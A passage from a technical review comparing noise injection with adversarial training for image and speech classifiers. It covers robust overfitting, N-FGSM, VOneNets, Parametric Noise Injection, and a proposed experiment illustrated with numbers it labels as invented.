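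It is less clear how well this describes real networks. For CIFAR-10, N · D is about 154 million before constant factors, several times the number of parameters in a WideResNet-28-10, but the bound gives a sufficient number of parameters, not the minimum. The exponential requirement holds for worst-case data, not for every dataset. Li and Li also assume that the classes are more than 2ε apart, citing distances that Yang and colleagues measured on only a sample of images. An adversarially trained network still classifies about half of its attacked test images correctly, so it can't be relying on memorised regions alone.

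More and colleagues prove a lower limit on the robust gap that applies to squared error when the labels contain noise:

robust gap ≥ s² − (√R + Lρ)²

The gap is test loss minus training loss, s² is the variance of the label noise, R is the clean training loss, L is the function's maximum allowed slope, and ρ is the ℓ2 budget. Label noise is unpredictable, so test loss is at least s², while a small L keeps the attacked training loss close to R. With s = 0.5, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, test loss is at least 0.25 and attacked training loss is at most 0.04, so the robust gap is at least 0.21.

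But the same reasoning gives a clean gap of at least s² − R, or 0.24 in this example. Fitting noisy labels therefore explains why a gap exists, but not why the robust gap is so much larger than the clean one. The data calculation and the memorising classifier both explain that difference.

Both describe where training can end up, but neither directly predicts when robust test accuracy will peak and start to fall, as it does in the curves. A reasonable guess is that the network first learns patterns that many pictures share, and later, with smaller weight updates, fits details of single pictures in ways that make it easier to attack on other pictures. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to sharp loss landscapes and to earlier experiments that attribute the fall to memorising non-robust training examples. The memorisation explanation fits this guess.

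### Noise before a single-step attack

Noise can prevent catastrophic overfitting by varying where the training examples land. Schwinn and colleagues add uniform noise of up to ε to each picture before the FGSM step, and they report robustness comparable to PGD training. De Jorge and colleagues use up to twice the budget in a method they call N-FGSM:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + η), y)), with η drawn uniformly from −2ε to 2ε

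An older method, RS-FGSM, also starts from a random point but then cuts the total change back to the budget. Suppose the budget ε is 8 intensity levels and the noise has moved a pixel by 6. An attack step of 8 in the same direction would bring the total to 14, and cutting it back to 8 leaves only 2 for the attack. N-FGSM skips this cut, so a pixel can move by as much as 24 in training, while tests still use a budget of 8.

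These results are for a PreActResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned, and it uses no noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4 | 0.0 | 1 |
| RS-FGSM | 84.1 | 46.1 | 1 |
| N-FGSM | 80.6 | 48.1 | 1 |
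| GradAlign | 81.9 | 48.1 | 3 |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation. Its clean accuracy here is 1.3 points lower than GradAlign's and 3.5 points lower than RS-FGSM's, although De Jorge and colleagues say that the larger noise preserves clean accuracy. They also say that RS-FGSM fails at this budget, which contradicts the 46.1% in their table. The advantage of the stronger noise is clearer at larger budgets. When they trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255, RS-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to 0%, while N-FGSM reached 50.2%, with 71.5% clean accuracy.

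The noise seems to work by smoothing the loss around each picture, so that a single gradient predicts well how the loss changes throughout the neighbourhood. This is consistent with the curvature penalty derived earlier for training with noise. Uniform noise of up to 16/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.036 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is moderate compared with the levels used in noise training.

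Noise did not stop robust overfitting. De Jorge and colleagues also trained both methods on a longer schedule like that of Rice's team:

| Training and checkpoint | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, long schedule, best | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| N-FGSM, long schedule, last | 83.2 | 36.6 |
| GradAlign, long schedule, best | 81.6 | 47.9 |
| GradAlign, long schedule, last | 84.1 | 36.2 |

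N-FGSM lost 11.9 points of robust accuracy after its peak, and GradAlign, which was run without noise, lost 11.7, so the noise gave no visible protection. N-FGSM avoided this decline in the earlier comparison because the short training schedule ended before it began. The choice of checkpoint also changes the loss in clean accuracy by 2.4 points, far more than in most of Rice's runs.

Noise does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting on every dataset. In Teymourian's tests on PathMNIST, the noise-based method N-FGSM had 74.9% clean accuracy but only 1.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. SORA, which adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss, reached 84.9% clean and 35.5% robust accuracy. SORA's developers ran this comparison with one fixed setting per method, which usually favours the new method. However, they also searched for better settings for the older methods and found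 none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

SORA also uses randomness, drawing a random step size for each pixel value, but on PathMNIST this mattered much less than adapting the step size. Removing the randomness lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.2%.

### Random and worst-case changes to the weights

Noise can also go into the weights during adversarial training, as in Parametric Noise Injection. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* takes the opposite approach and changes the weights in the direction that hurts most:

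min over w of ( max over v of robust training loss at w + v ), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ in every layer l

Here w is the weights, v is the change to them, and γ limits the change to a fixed fraction of each layer's size. In each training step the method:

1. attacks the batch of pictures as usual;
2. moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked pictures;
3. calculates the weight update at that worse position;
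4. removes the temporary change and keeps the update.

With a ten-step attack this adds roughly one gradient calculation to eleven.

The idea came from measuring how quickly the robust training loss rises when the weights move in a random direction. Before the best checkpoint, the loss was flat around the weights, and afterwards it became sharper as the robust gap grew. Across training methods, flatter losses also went with smaller gaps. The adversarial examples had to be recalculated each time the weights moved. Two earlier studies reused old ones, which underestimates the loss, and did not find the connection.

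However, neither a flat loss nor a small train-test gap is enough to make a network robust. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it had reached only about 60% accuracy on attacked training images.

A short worst-case change to the weights raises the loss far more than a random change of the same length. For a change v and a gradient g, the worst direction raises the loss by about ‖v‖ · ‖g‖. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √p, where p is the number of weights. With 10 million weights, that factor is about 3,200. A random change is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so these effects cancel on average and only the much weaker curvature term remains.

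Random weight noise would have to be much larger than worst-case weight changes to flatten the loss as strongly, and large noise also disturbs clean predictions. This argument is only about mechanism. The 2020 paper reports that worst-case changes improve the robust accuracy of several adversarial training methods, but a fair test of random noise would tune the noise size separately and track all four curves.

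### More data and other regularisers

Rice and colleagues tried several ordinary remedies for overfitting on a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. The last row shows the result of adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard network.

| Remedy | Clean, best (%) | Robust, best (%) | Clean, end (%) | Robust, end (%) |
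|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping by validation | 81.8 | 53.1 | – | – |
| Penalty on squared weights | 85.1 | 53.6 | 84.3 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 83.6 | 53.3 | 83.2 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 81.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra pictures | 82.8 | 59.8 | 77.0 | 52.9 |

The first four remedies are about equally robust at their best checkpoints, and Rice's team conclude that early stopping is as good as any of them. The remedies differ more in clean accuracy. The network with a stronger penalty on squared weights scores 3.3 points higher on clean data than the early-stopped one, with almost the same robustness. This gain needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because each figure comes from a single checkpoint and the paper gives two different values for this network's final robust error (55.2%, used here, fits its other figures). Dropout would be worth including in such a test, since it narrowed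 the clean gap for Yang and colleagues.

The extra images are the only remedy that clearly raised the peak, and they also largely removed the steady decline. The 6.9-point difference between the best and last checkpoints comes mainly from large swings between epochs. Robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points even after training had converged, and clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points over the last five epochs. In a run this unstable, how much clean accuracy is lost by using the last checkpoint depends heavily on chance.

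Much larger generated datasets seem to have reduced the problem further. The last checkpoint of Wu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 transformer, after 10,000 epochs, was still more robust than the RobustBench leader. A late fall of 8 points would be hard to reconcile with that result, though the evidence is indirect because it doesn't compare a run's best checkpoint with its last.

Robust overfitting is still a problem with ordinary amounts of training data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly reduce it. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images alone therefore still requires tracking robust accuracy on validation data, even if the experimenter cares mainly about clean accuracy.

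## Direct comparisons of stochastic and adversarially trained networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that tested either noise or adversarial training, each with its own networks, baselines and attacks. A few studies tested both. In one, a noisy network lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one lost 13.2, although the two were about equally accurate under attack. The attacks were much weaker than the ones the adversarially trained network had trained on, so this result doesn't establish that noise provides the same robustness with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

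Noise did much worse in an early control experiment. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports training a network with random noise that had the same largest change per pixel, ε, as the attack. Single-step adversarial examples still caused errors 86.2% of the time when the noise moved every pixel up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% of the time when the noise was uniform between −ε and ε. This fits the linear model described earlier, in which independent noise mostly cancels while an attacker's changes add up. Most of the later studies use larger noise and add it inside the network.

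### A noisy model of the visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first block of several image classifiers with a model of the primary visual cortex, where the brain's cortex begins to process what the eyes see. They call the resulting networks VOneNets. The new front end works in three steps:

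1. A bank of Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns, responds to edges of particular widths and orientations. The filters follow measurements of nerve cells and don't change in training.
2. Half of the 512 channels keep only positive responses. The other half combine pairs of filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the response depends less on an edge's exact position.
3. Gaussian noise is added to every response, with a variance equal to the response itself. This imitates the roughly Poisson variation in how often a real cell fires.

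A trainable layer then compresses the channels, and the rest of the network trains as usual. The noise is large and stays on during both training and inference. The front end scales its responses to average 0.324 spikes, the level measured in real cells over 25 milliseconds. A response of that size gets noise with a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57.

The main comparison uses ResNet50 on ImageNet. The third network below was trained on noise optimised to make it misclassify images and on images with altered textures.

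| Network | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Corrupted (%) | Mean of the three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 43.6 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 49.0 |
| Optimised input noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 54.3 |

The VOneNet has the highest mean, 5.3 points above the adversarially trained network. But that mean gives clean, attacked and corrupted images equal weight, and the VOneNet's lead comes entirely from the clean and corrupted ones. The two networks are nearly equal on attacked images.

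Even that near-equality depends on the choice of attacks. The "attacked" column averages six PGD attacks, with two budgets in each of three norms. The two ℓ∞ budgets are 1/1020 and 1/255, while the adversarially trained network was trained against 4/255, four times the larger one. At 4/255, the VOneNet's accuracy falls to nearly chance. The adversarially trained network lost clean accuracy in exchange for robustness that these tests hardly measure. Its accuracy drops by only 10.1 points between clean and attacked images, compared with 20.6 for the VOneNet.

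A better comparison would include a network adversarially trained at 1/255 or less, which would probably lose much less than 13.2 points of clean accuracy. The table shows that a VOneNet can match a strongly defended network against weak attacks while keeping 9.3 points more clean accuracy. It doesn't show which method loses less clean accuracy for the same robustness.

The VOneNet's loss of clean accuracy is also measured more reliably than the adversarially trained network's. Dapello and Marques's team trained the standard ResNet50 and the VOneNet with the same procedure, using three random starts for each, so the VOneNet's 3.9-point loss has a good baseline. They downloaded the adversarially trained network from another team, so its 13.2-point loss may partly reflect differences in training, although the comparable loss on RobustBench is close, at 12.5 points.

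Misleading gradients probably explain little of the VOneNet's robustness. The attacks averaged the gradient over ten noise draws per step, which lowered accuracy at ℓ∞ 1/255 from 36.4% to 30.3%. On a sample of 500 images, using 128 draws and a better step size lowered accuracy from about 29% to 26%. If accuracy fell by a similar 3 points under all six attacks, the VOneNet would still be far more accurate under attack than the standard network.

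### How much clean accuracy the noise itself removes

The VOneNet differs from the standard network in both its front end and its noise. To separate them, Dapello, Marques and colleagues trained the same design from scratch without the noise. Their reported differences imply these accuracies:

| Network | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
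| Front end without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| Front end with noise | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The fixed front end accounts for 1.3 points of the lost clean accuracy, and the noise accounts for the other 2.6. The noise also produces nearly all the robustness to attack, but it slightly lowers accuracy on corrupted images.

The paper doesn't report the trained VOneNet's accuracy on clean images with its noise turned off, so we can't tell how much of the 2.6-point drop comes from changed weights and how much from random errors caused by the noise. VOneNets also classify each image in a single pass, and averaging several passes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

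The choice of filters can affect clean accuracy more than the noise does. Removing the filters with the finest stripes lowered clean accuracy by another 4.7 points and accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, but raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 1.9 points. Networks with only 64 or 128 channels were the most robust to attack, but clean accuracy was higher with more channels. This may be because each channel has its own noise, so with more channels the next layer can average out more of it.

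The complete front end raised the average of attacked and corrupted accuracy by 18 points over the standard network. Adding the same kind of noise to an ordinary ResNet50, after its first block, raised it by less than half as much. The results for this noise-only network don't include accuracy on clean pictures, so we can't say how much clean accuracy it lost.

Much of the VOneNet's robustness comes from its trained weights. With noise turned off during both attack and classification, it kept more than half of its robustness gain over the standard network. This test has no random gradients to mislead PGD, and another attack, which searches along the boundary between classes, gave nearly the same results.

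### Why noise hides attacks and also blurs classes

Dapello, Feather and colleagues passed many slightly altered copies of one picture through a network and recorded the activations at each layer, which form a cloud of points. They did this for a standard ResNet50, an adversarially trained ResNet50 and two VOneNets, one with the original noise and one with Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

In the adversarially trained network, small changes to the picture caused only small changes in the responses from layer to layer. In the VOneNets, the noise spread the responses much more widely, but when the attack was weak, the responses to attacked copies varied about as much as the responses to repeated noisy passes of the clean picture. The attacked copies came from single-step attacks with random starts, but randomly chosen changes of the same size gave similar results. The measurements therefore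 describe how the networks respond to small changes in general more than to the worst ones.

The paper's explanation is that noise makes the clean and attacked clouds overlap, so the later layers often can't tell which they have received. The same noise makes clouds from different classes overlap as well. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every direction, two clouds whose centres are a distance d apart have this overlap:

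overlap = 2 · Φ(−d / (2s))

It is 1 for identical clouds and close to 0 for clouds that hardly meet. If an attack moves a picture's centre by d, it can lower the chance of a correct answer by at most 1 − overlap, whatever the later layers do with the activations. Suppose an attack moves the centre by 1, and pictures of two equally common classes have centres 6 apart:

| Noise (s) | Overlap of clean and attacked (%) | Overlap of the two classes (%) | Best possible clean accuracy (%) | Guaranteed accuracy under attack at that clean accuracy (%) |
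|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0 | 100 | 32 |
| 1 | 62 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 62 |
| 2 | 80 | 13 | 93.3 | 74 |
| 4 | 90 | 45 | 77.3 | 67 |

Clean accuracy falls as the noise grows, but the guaranteed accuracy under attack rises and then falls. At s = 4, the attack can do little extra damage, but the classes have become hard to tell apart.

Dapello and Feather's team trained a small VOneNet on CIFAR-10 with six random starts, adding noise at levels from 0.01 to 10 to a layer whose average activation was 0.42. As the noise rose, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under attack peaked at an intermediate noise level. Clean and attacked activations also became harder to separate with a linear classifier, and the classes became harder to tell apart. With Poisson-like noise, accuracy under attack rose and then levelled off. The team suggests this is because Poisson-like noise grows with each unit's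 activation, while Gaussian noise is equally large for all units.

The measured overlap is not a guarantee like the one in the table, because the attacked cloud mixes many different perturbations of a picture. Together, they can overlap with the clean cloud more than any single perturbation does, and an attacker needs only one that overlaps little. The experiment also included no adversarially trained network, so it supports the explanation of how noise works but doesn't compare noise with adversarial training.

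If noise lowers clean accuracy mainly by making classes overlap, the loss should appear mostly as a poorer fit to the training images, because noise blurs training and test images alike. But the paper, its supplement and the original VOneNet study don't report training accuracy or clean generalisation gaps, so we can't tell whether the noisy networks in these two studies fitted the training images less well or generalised less well.

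### Speech networks with noise in training but not at test

The speech experiment by Dapello, Feather and colleagues is a more closely matched comparison of the two methods. Their networks had to recognise which of 793 words a speaker says in the middle of a two-second clip. Each network turned the sound into a cochleagram, a map of the energy at each frequency over time that imitates the inner ear, and then passed it through a ResNet50. One network had Gaussian noise added to the cochleagram. Another had no such noise and was trained against five-step PGD attacks on the sound wave, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, or 1% of the clips' typical amplitude.

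The noisy network was most robust at σ = 0.125, where the noise was about as large as the average cochleagram value. At that noise level, its accuracy under attack was only slightly below the adversarially trained network's. Training it took about 18 hours, compared with 114 for adversarial training.

When the noise was on in training but off at test, the network was less robust than with noise throughout, but clearly more robust than the standard network. Overlapping clouds can't explain the remaining robustness, because without noise each clip produces one fixed set of activations. Training with noise must have changed the weights in a way that made the network more robust. The geometry supports this explanation, since the clouds of altered clips in the later layers looked much like those in the adversarially trained network.

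These networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a training length of 150 epochs, and the adversarially trained one was tested on attacks of the size it had trained on. The main objection to the ImageNet comparison therefore does not apply here. However, the team chose the noise level based on accuracy under attack, measured with the same kind of test they then reported, which favours the noise method. Each test used only 100 clips, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of 5 percentage points for one set of clips, or about 2 for five separate sets. This makes the small difference between the two methods uncertain. Under ℓ2 attacks, the adversarially trained network was the most robust of all.

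All the speech networks, including the standard one, trained on clips mixed with background sounds, some louder than the speech. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding cochleagram noise to audio that is already noisy. Dapello and Feather's team plot the accuracies instead of listing them, so a loss of a point or two in clean accuracy is hard to read off.

### Learned noise on top of adversarial training

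Parametric Noise Injection adds noise to adversarial training, so it tests whether the two methods work better together. Rakin and colleagues report that noise on the weights improved both clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They repeated the comparison with deeper networks and with wider ones. Each cell below gives clean accuracy first and accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255 second:

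| Network | Adversarial training alone (%) | With noise, on at test (%) | With noise, off at test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8 / 39.1 | 84.9 / 45.9 | 85.5 / 31.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 85.6 / 42.1 | 85.9 / 43.5 | 86.4 / 35.3 |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9 / 40.8 | 84.7 / 48.5 | 86.0 / 39.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5 / 40.1 | 86.8 / 46.3 | 87.3 / 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 85.8 / 42.0 | 86.0 / 46.7 | 87.0 / 38.4 |
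| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 86.3 / 43.1 | 86.2 / 46.1 | 86.8 / 39.1 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 87.5 / 46.1 | 87.7 / 49.1 | 88.1 / 43.8 |

The 1.1-point gain in clean accuracy is specific to ResNet-20. Over all seven networks, the average gain is 0.1 points, and two networks lost clean accuracy. The paper averages over five trials to account for randomness in the noise and the attack. These trials don't seem to include training runs from different random starts, so differences of a point between networks could easily be chance. Robust accuracy rose more consistently, by 4.7 points on average.

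Turning the noise off at test time changes the results. Clean accuracy is higher than with adversarial training alone in all seven networks, by 0.8 points on average, but robust accuracy is lower in six of them, by 3.4 points on average over all seven. The training loss is a likely cause. The noisy networks were trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, while Rakin's team describe their baseline as the method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues found that mixing in clean images, without any noise, also raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Running the baseline with the same mix would show how much the noise contributes.

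The improvement in robustness therefore appears almost entirely when the noise is on at test, whereas the VOneNets and the speech network kept much of their improvement with the noise off. Rakin's team argue that random gradients do not explain the improvement, because a ResNet-18's robust accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps and stayed above that of adversarial training alone even at 100 steps. That is reasonable evidence, but the figures in the table come from seven steps, and the attack as described uses one noise draw per step instead of averaging many.

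The learned noise levels also suggest that noise makes the training images harder to fit. Ordinary training reduced the noise multiplier α to below 0.01 in every layer of ResNet-20, nearly eliminating the noise. Adversarial training left noise mainly in the early layers. One layer's multiplier reached 0.77, but 12 of the 20 ended below 0.01.

Rakin's team also compare their method with networks that use noise without adversarial training. The self-ensemble of Liu and colleagues has 87.5% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained ResNet-20 widened fourfold has 87% and 46.1%. On these figures, noise alone gives about the same clean accuracy with less robustness, but the comparison is weak because the self-ensemble uses a different architecture, ResNeXt.

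### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Noise and adversarial training may affect clean accuracy in similar ways because both push the boundary between classes away from the pictures. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the flat boundary used earlier to explain randomised smoothing. With a flat boundary, the error rate in noise is enough to predict how close the nearest adversarial example is. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, the same formula puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. The noise moves a CIFAR-sized picture by about 0.1 · √3072 ≈ 5.5, so an attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller.

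Ford's team tested this prediction on real networks, including a standard network, one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. For each test picture, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For most pictures, these measurements were close to the flat-boundary prediction. Both noise and adversarial training improved both measures, but noise training had the larger effect on errors in noise, and adversarial training on the distance to the nearest error.

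The two methods are hard to match for robustness because the match depends on how robustness is measured. Suppose a researcher adjusts the noise level σ and the adversarial perturbation size ε until two networks make equally many errors in noise. The adversarially trained network will probably be more robust to attack, but the comparison will omit that advantage, so its extra loss of clean accuracy will seem to bring no benefit. If the researcher instead matches the networks under attack, the noise-trained network will probably do better in noise, and the comparison will omit that advantage too. Any comparison of clean accuracy at "equal robustness" therefore needs to state which measure of robustness was used.

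Both kinds of training also did much worse than ordinary training on severe fog and on pictures with very low contrast. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 55.3% accuracy on the lowest-contrast pictures, compared with 85.7% for the standard network. On foggy ImageNet pictures in the VOneNet study, accuracy was 8.4% for the adversarially trained ResNet50, 30.1% for the VOneNet and 43.6% for the standard network. An average over all kinds of corruption can hide losses like these.

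Ford and colleagues also report both training and test accuracy under noise, which is rare. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.15, drawing new noise for every batch. With this noise added, the network classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images. This gap of 22.4 points is similar to the robust gaps of adversarially trained networks.

The 99.9% accuracy on the training set complicates the overlap explanation, because no network could have reached it if noisy pictures of different classes had overlapped much. At this noise level, the errors on noisy test pictures come almost entirely from poor generalisation. Training with noise therefore need not cause underfitting, though this result doesn't show how much the network's clean accuracy depends on its fit to the training set and how much on the generalisation gap. Stronger noise, or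 noise added to a layer that has already discarded much of the picture, could still make the classes overlap and worsen the fit.

### Comparing σ with ε

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, tried to get the effect of adversarial training without adversarial examples. They add Gaussian noise before the first activation function during training and remove it at inference. Instead of sampling the noise, they use formulas to track its mean and variance through the network. They train the network for accurate mean outputs and a high probability that the correct class scores higher than the others.

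On MNIST, clean accuracy fell as the noise level σ increased, and it also fell as the attack budget ε in adversarial training increased. The paper says this experiment is not a quantitative comparison. The two curves are similar, but they don't show which σ corresponds to which ε, or which method loses less clean accuracy for the same robustness. Many kinds of regularisation would also lower clean accuracy as their strength increased.

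The paper's claims about accuracy are also inconsistent. According to its discussion, the method makes networks robust without lowering accuracy compared with ordinary training, but its MNIST curve shows accuracy falling as σ increases. A small σ may cause no visible loss, but robustness also grows with σ, so the paper needs to show both robustness and unchanged accuracy at the same noise level. The main robustness plots for MNIST and CIFAR-10 compare the noise-trained networks with standard ones, so they support the claim that the method improves robustness, but not the abstract's claim that it makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does.

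The paper's formulas also raise doubts because they overstate the noise that reaches the next layer. For an input with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the activation function, which sets negative values to zero, gives an output with a mean of about 0.40σ and a standard deviation of about 0.58σ. The paper approximates these as 0 and σ, so its σ isn't quite comparable to σ in a study that samples its noise. The trained network may still be robust, and because it has no noise at inference, PGD can test it without averaging gradients.

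Arous and colleagues also let one MNIST network learn σ, which started at 1.9 and settled at 0.7. They conclude that some noise is optimal. In Rakin's networks, however, the noise fell almost to zero under ordinary training, so Arous's result may depend on the loss or the approximation. A single starting value is also little evidence for an optimum.

### What each study kept the same

The table covers the comparisons that include both kinds of network. It leaves out the CIFAR-10 experiment with VOneNets, which had no adversarially trained network.

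| Study | Architecture | Robustness | Training data | Attack | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello, Marques and colleagues, ImageNet | Different first block | Similar under weak attacks only | Same dataset, separate training recipes | Same budgets, ten gradient draws for noise | One downloaded, one trained by the team |
| Dapello, Feather and colleagues, ImageNet | Different first block | Not matched | Same dataset, separate training recipes | Same budgets | Downloaded, except the Gaussian VOneNet |
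| Dapello, Feather and colleagues, speech | Same apart from the noise layer | Similar at the training budget | Same | Same budgets, eight gradient draws for noise | Same training length, no selection rule given |
| Rakin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Same | Not matched | Same pictures, possibly a different share of clean ones | Same seven-step PGD | No selection rule given |
| Ford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Similar | Not matched | Same dataset, separate training code | Same PGD | One released, one trained by the team |
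| Arous and colleagues, MNIST | Not stated for adversarial training | Not matched | Same dataset | No direct comparison in the main plots | No selection rule given |

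## An experiment that separates the effects

The comparisons in the previous section don't show how much clean accuracy noise removes, how much adversarial training removes, or whether the two losses add up in a network that gets both. An experiment with six groups of networks can answer these questions by combining each of three noise settings (no noise, training-only noise and inference noise) with ordinary and adversarial training. All groups use the same architecture, images, augmentation, number of weight updates and tuning effort.

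### The order of work

1. Set aside validation images before training anything, and leave the test images alone until step 6.
2. Write down the test attack and its budget, the noise level for the noisy pictures, and the rules for choosing settings and checkpoints.
3. Train one network at every combination of σ and ε in the sweep, including zero for each.
4. Choose the settings to compare, using only the validation images.
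5. Train the chosen settings again from at least five new random starts.
6. Measure the six accuracy figures for each network, at the checkpoint chosen by validation and at the final one.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with half and a quarter of the training images.

The two noise groups can share one noise-trained network if they use the same σ. Testing it once with its noise off and once with it on gives both groups' scores, and random initialization can't cause any difference between them. If the best σ differs between the groups, each needs its own network, and the experiment needs six kinds of training instead of five.

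Adversarial training accounts for most of the sweep's computation. Five noise levels and four budgets, counting zero in both, make 20 combinations. Five of these need no attack. With a ten-step attack, each of the other 15 takes about eleven times the computation of ordinary training, so the sweep takes about as much as 170 ordinary runs. Running the whole sweep five times would take about 850, so only the chosen settings get repeated runs. Those runs need new random starts because the network that did best in the sweep probably did so partly by chance.

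Choosing the checkpoint with the highest sum of clean and robust validation accuracy works for all six groups. Clean accuracy alone suits a standard network but misses robust overfitting. Robust accuracy alone catches the overfitting, but in a standard network it stays near zero and doesn't distinguish checkpoints. The sum still works there because it nearly equals clean accuracy.

All six groups face the same attack budget at test time. AutoAttack suits the networks without inference noise, but those with it need attacks that average gradients over noise draws. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square, its gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. In one such case, Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A network that triggers the warning needs a stronger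 attack before its robust accuracy can be compared with that of other networks.

### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) pairs adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with standard ones of the same architecture. Three of the pairs use a WideResNet-34-10, whose standard version has 95.26% clean accuracy:

| Adversarially trained network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean-accuracy cost |
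|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.20 | 44.83 | 8.06 |
| B | 84.92 | 53.08 | 10.34 |
| C | 83.48 | 53.34 | 11.78 |

Network A loses the least clean accuracy, but it is also more than 8 points less robust than the others, so its smaller loss doesn't show that its training method is better. B and C are almost equally robust, so B's 1.4-point lead in clean accuracy is a real advantage, provided it would persist if the training were repeated.

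Published networks rarely match as closely as B and C, so the protocol sweeps σ and ε to create matches. Each setting gives one pair of clean and robust accuracies, and the pairs for each method form a curve. Suppose adversarial training at ε = 8/255 gives 87.0% clean and 50% robust accuracy. With inference noise added, the figures are 85.5% and 53% at the same ε, and 88.3% and 49% at ε = 6/255. All robust accuracies use a test budget of 8/255.

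At the same training budget, the noise seems to cost 1.5 points of clean accuracy. But 50% is a quarter of the way from 49% to 53%, so the noisy curve has this clean accuracy at 50% robust accuracy:

88.3 − 0.25 · (88.3 − 85.5) = 87.6%

That is 0.6 points more than adversarial training alone. The noise made the network more robust than this comparison required, so ε could be reduced, which raised clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between neighbouring settings is accurate enough if the settings are close together. Training an extra network near the crossing point is a good way to check the interpolation.

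The two curves also have to overlap in robustness. Noise alone seldom gives much robustness at 8/255, so comparing it with adversarial training requires a smaller test budget, such as 2/255, and networks adversarially trained with ε at or below that budget. The VOneNet study lacked such networks. If the curves still don't overlap, the two methods can't be compared at equal robustness, and extending a curve past its last point would be guesswork.

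Comparing each method at its best setting is more practical, because it shows what somebody would get by using the method as intended, but "best" is hard to define. Choosing by clean accuracy alone would usually push ε towards zero, which removes the treatment. A workable rule for the adversarial groups is to find the highest robust validation accuracy, keep every setting within sampling error of it, and take the one with the highest clean validation accuracy. For training-only noise without adversarial training, σ can be chosen by clean validation accuracy, since the aim is often to improve clean accuracy.

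### A full example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The networks train on a dataset like CIFAR-10, with the same σ in every noisy group and ε = 8/255 in every adversarial group. Each figure is the mean of five runs, each measured at the checkpoint chosen by validation.

| Group (invented) | Clean train | Clean test | Noisy train | Noisy test | Attacked train | Attacked test |
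|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 95.0 | 70 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Training-only noise | 99.2 | 94.6 | 97 | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Inference noise | 97.0 | 92.5 | 95 | 87 | 14 | 12 |
| Adversarial | 98.0 | 87.0 | 96 | 85 | 74 | 50 |
| Adversarial, training-only noise | 96.5 | 87.3 | 95 | 86 | 67 | 51 |
| Adversarial, inference noise | 93.5 | 85.5 | 92 | 84 | 63 | 53 |

The noisy and attacked columns show whether the treatments worked at all. Here noise training raised accuracy on noisy test pictures from 66% to 89%, but gave almost no robustness to attack unless the noise stayed on. The clean columns give the costs, which the identity from the first section splits into poorer fit and a larger gap:

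| Group (invented) | Cost | Fall in clean training accuracy | Growth of clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
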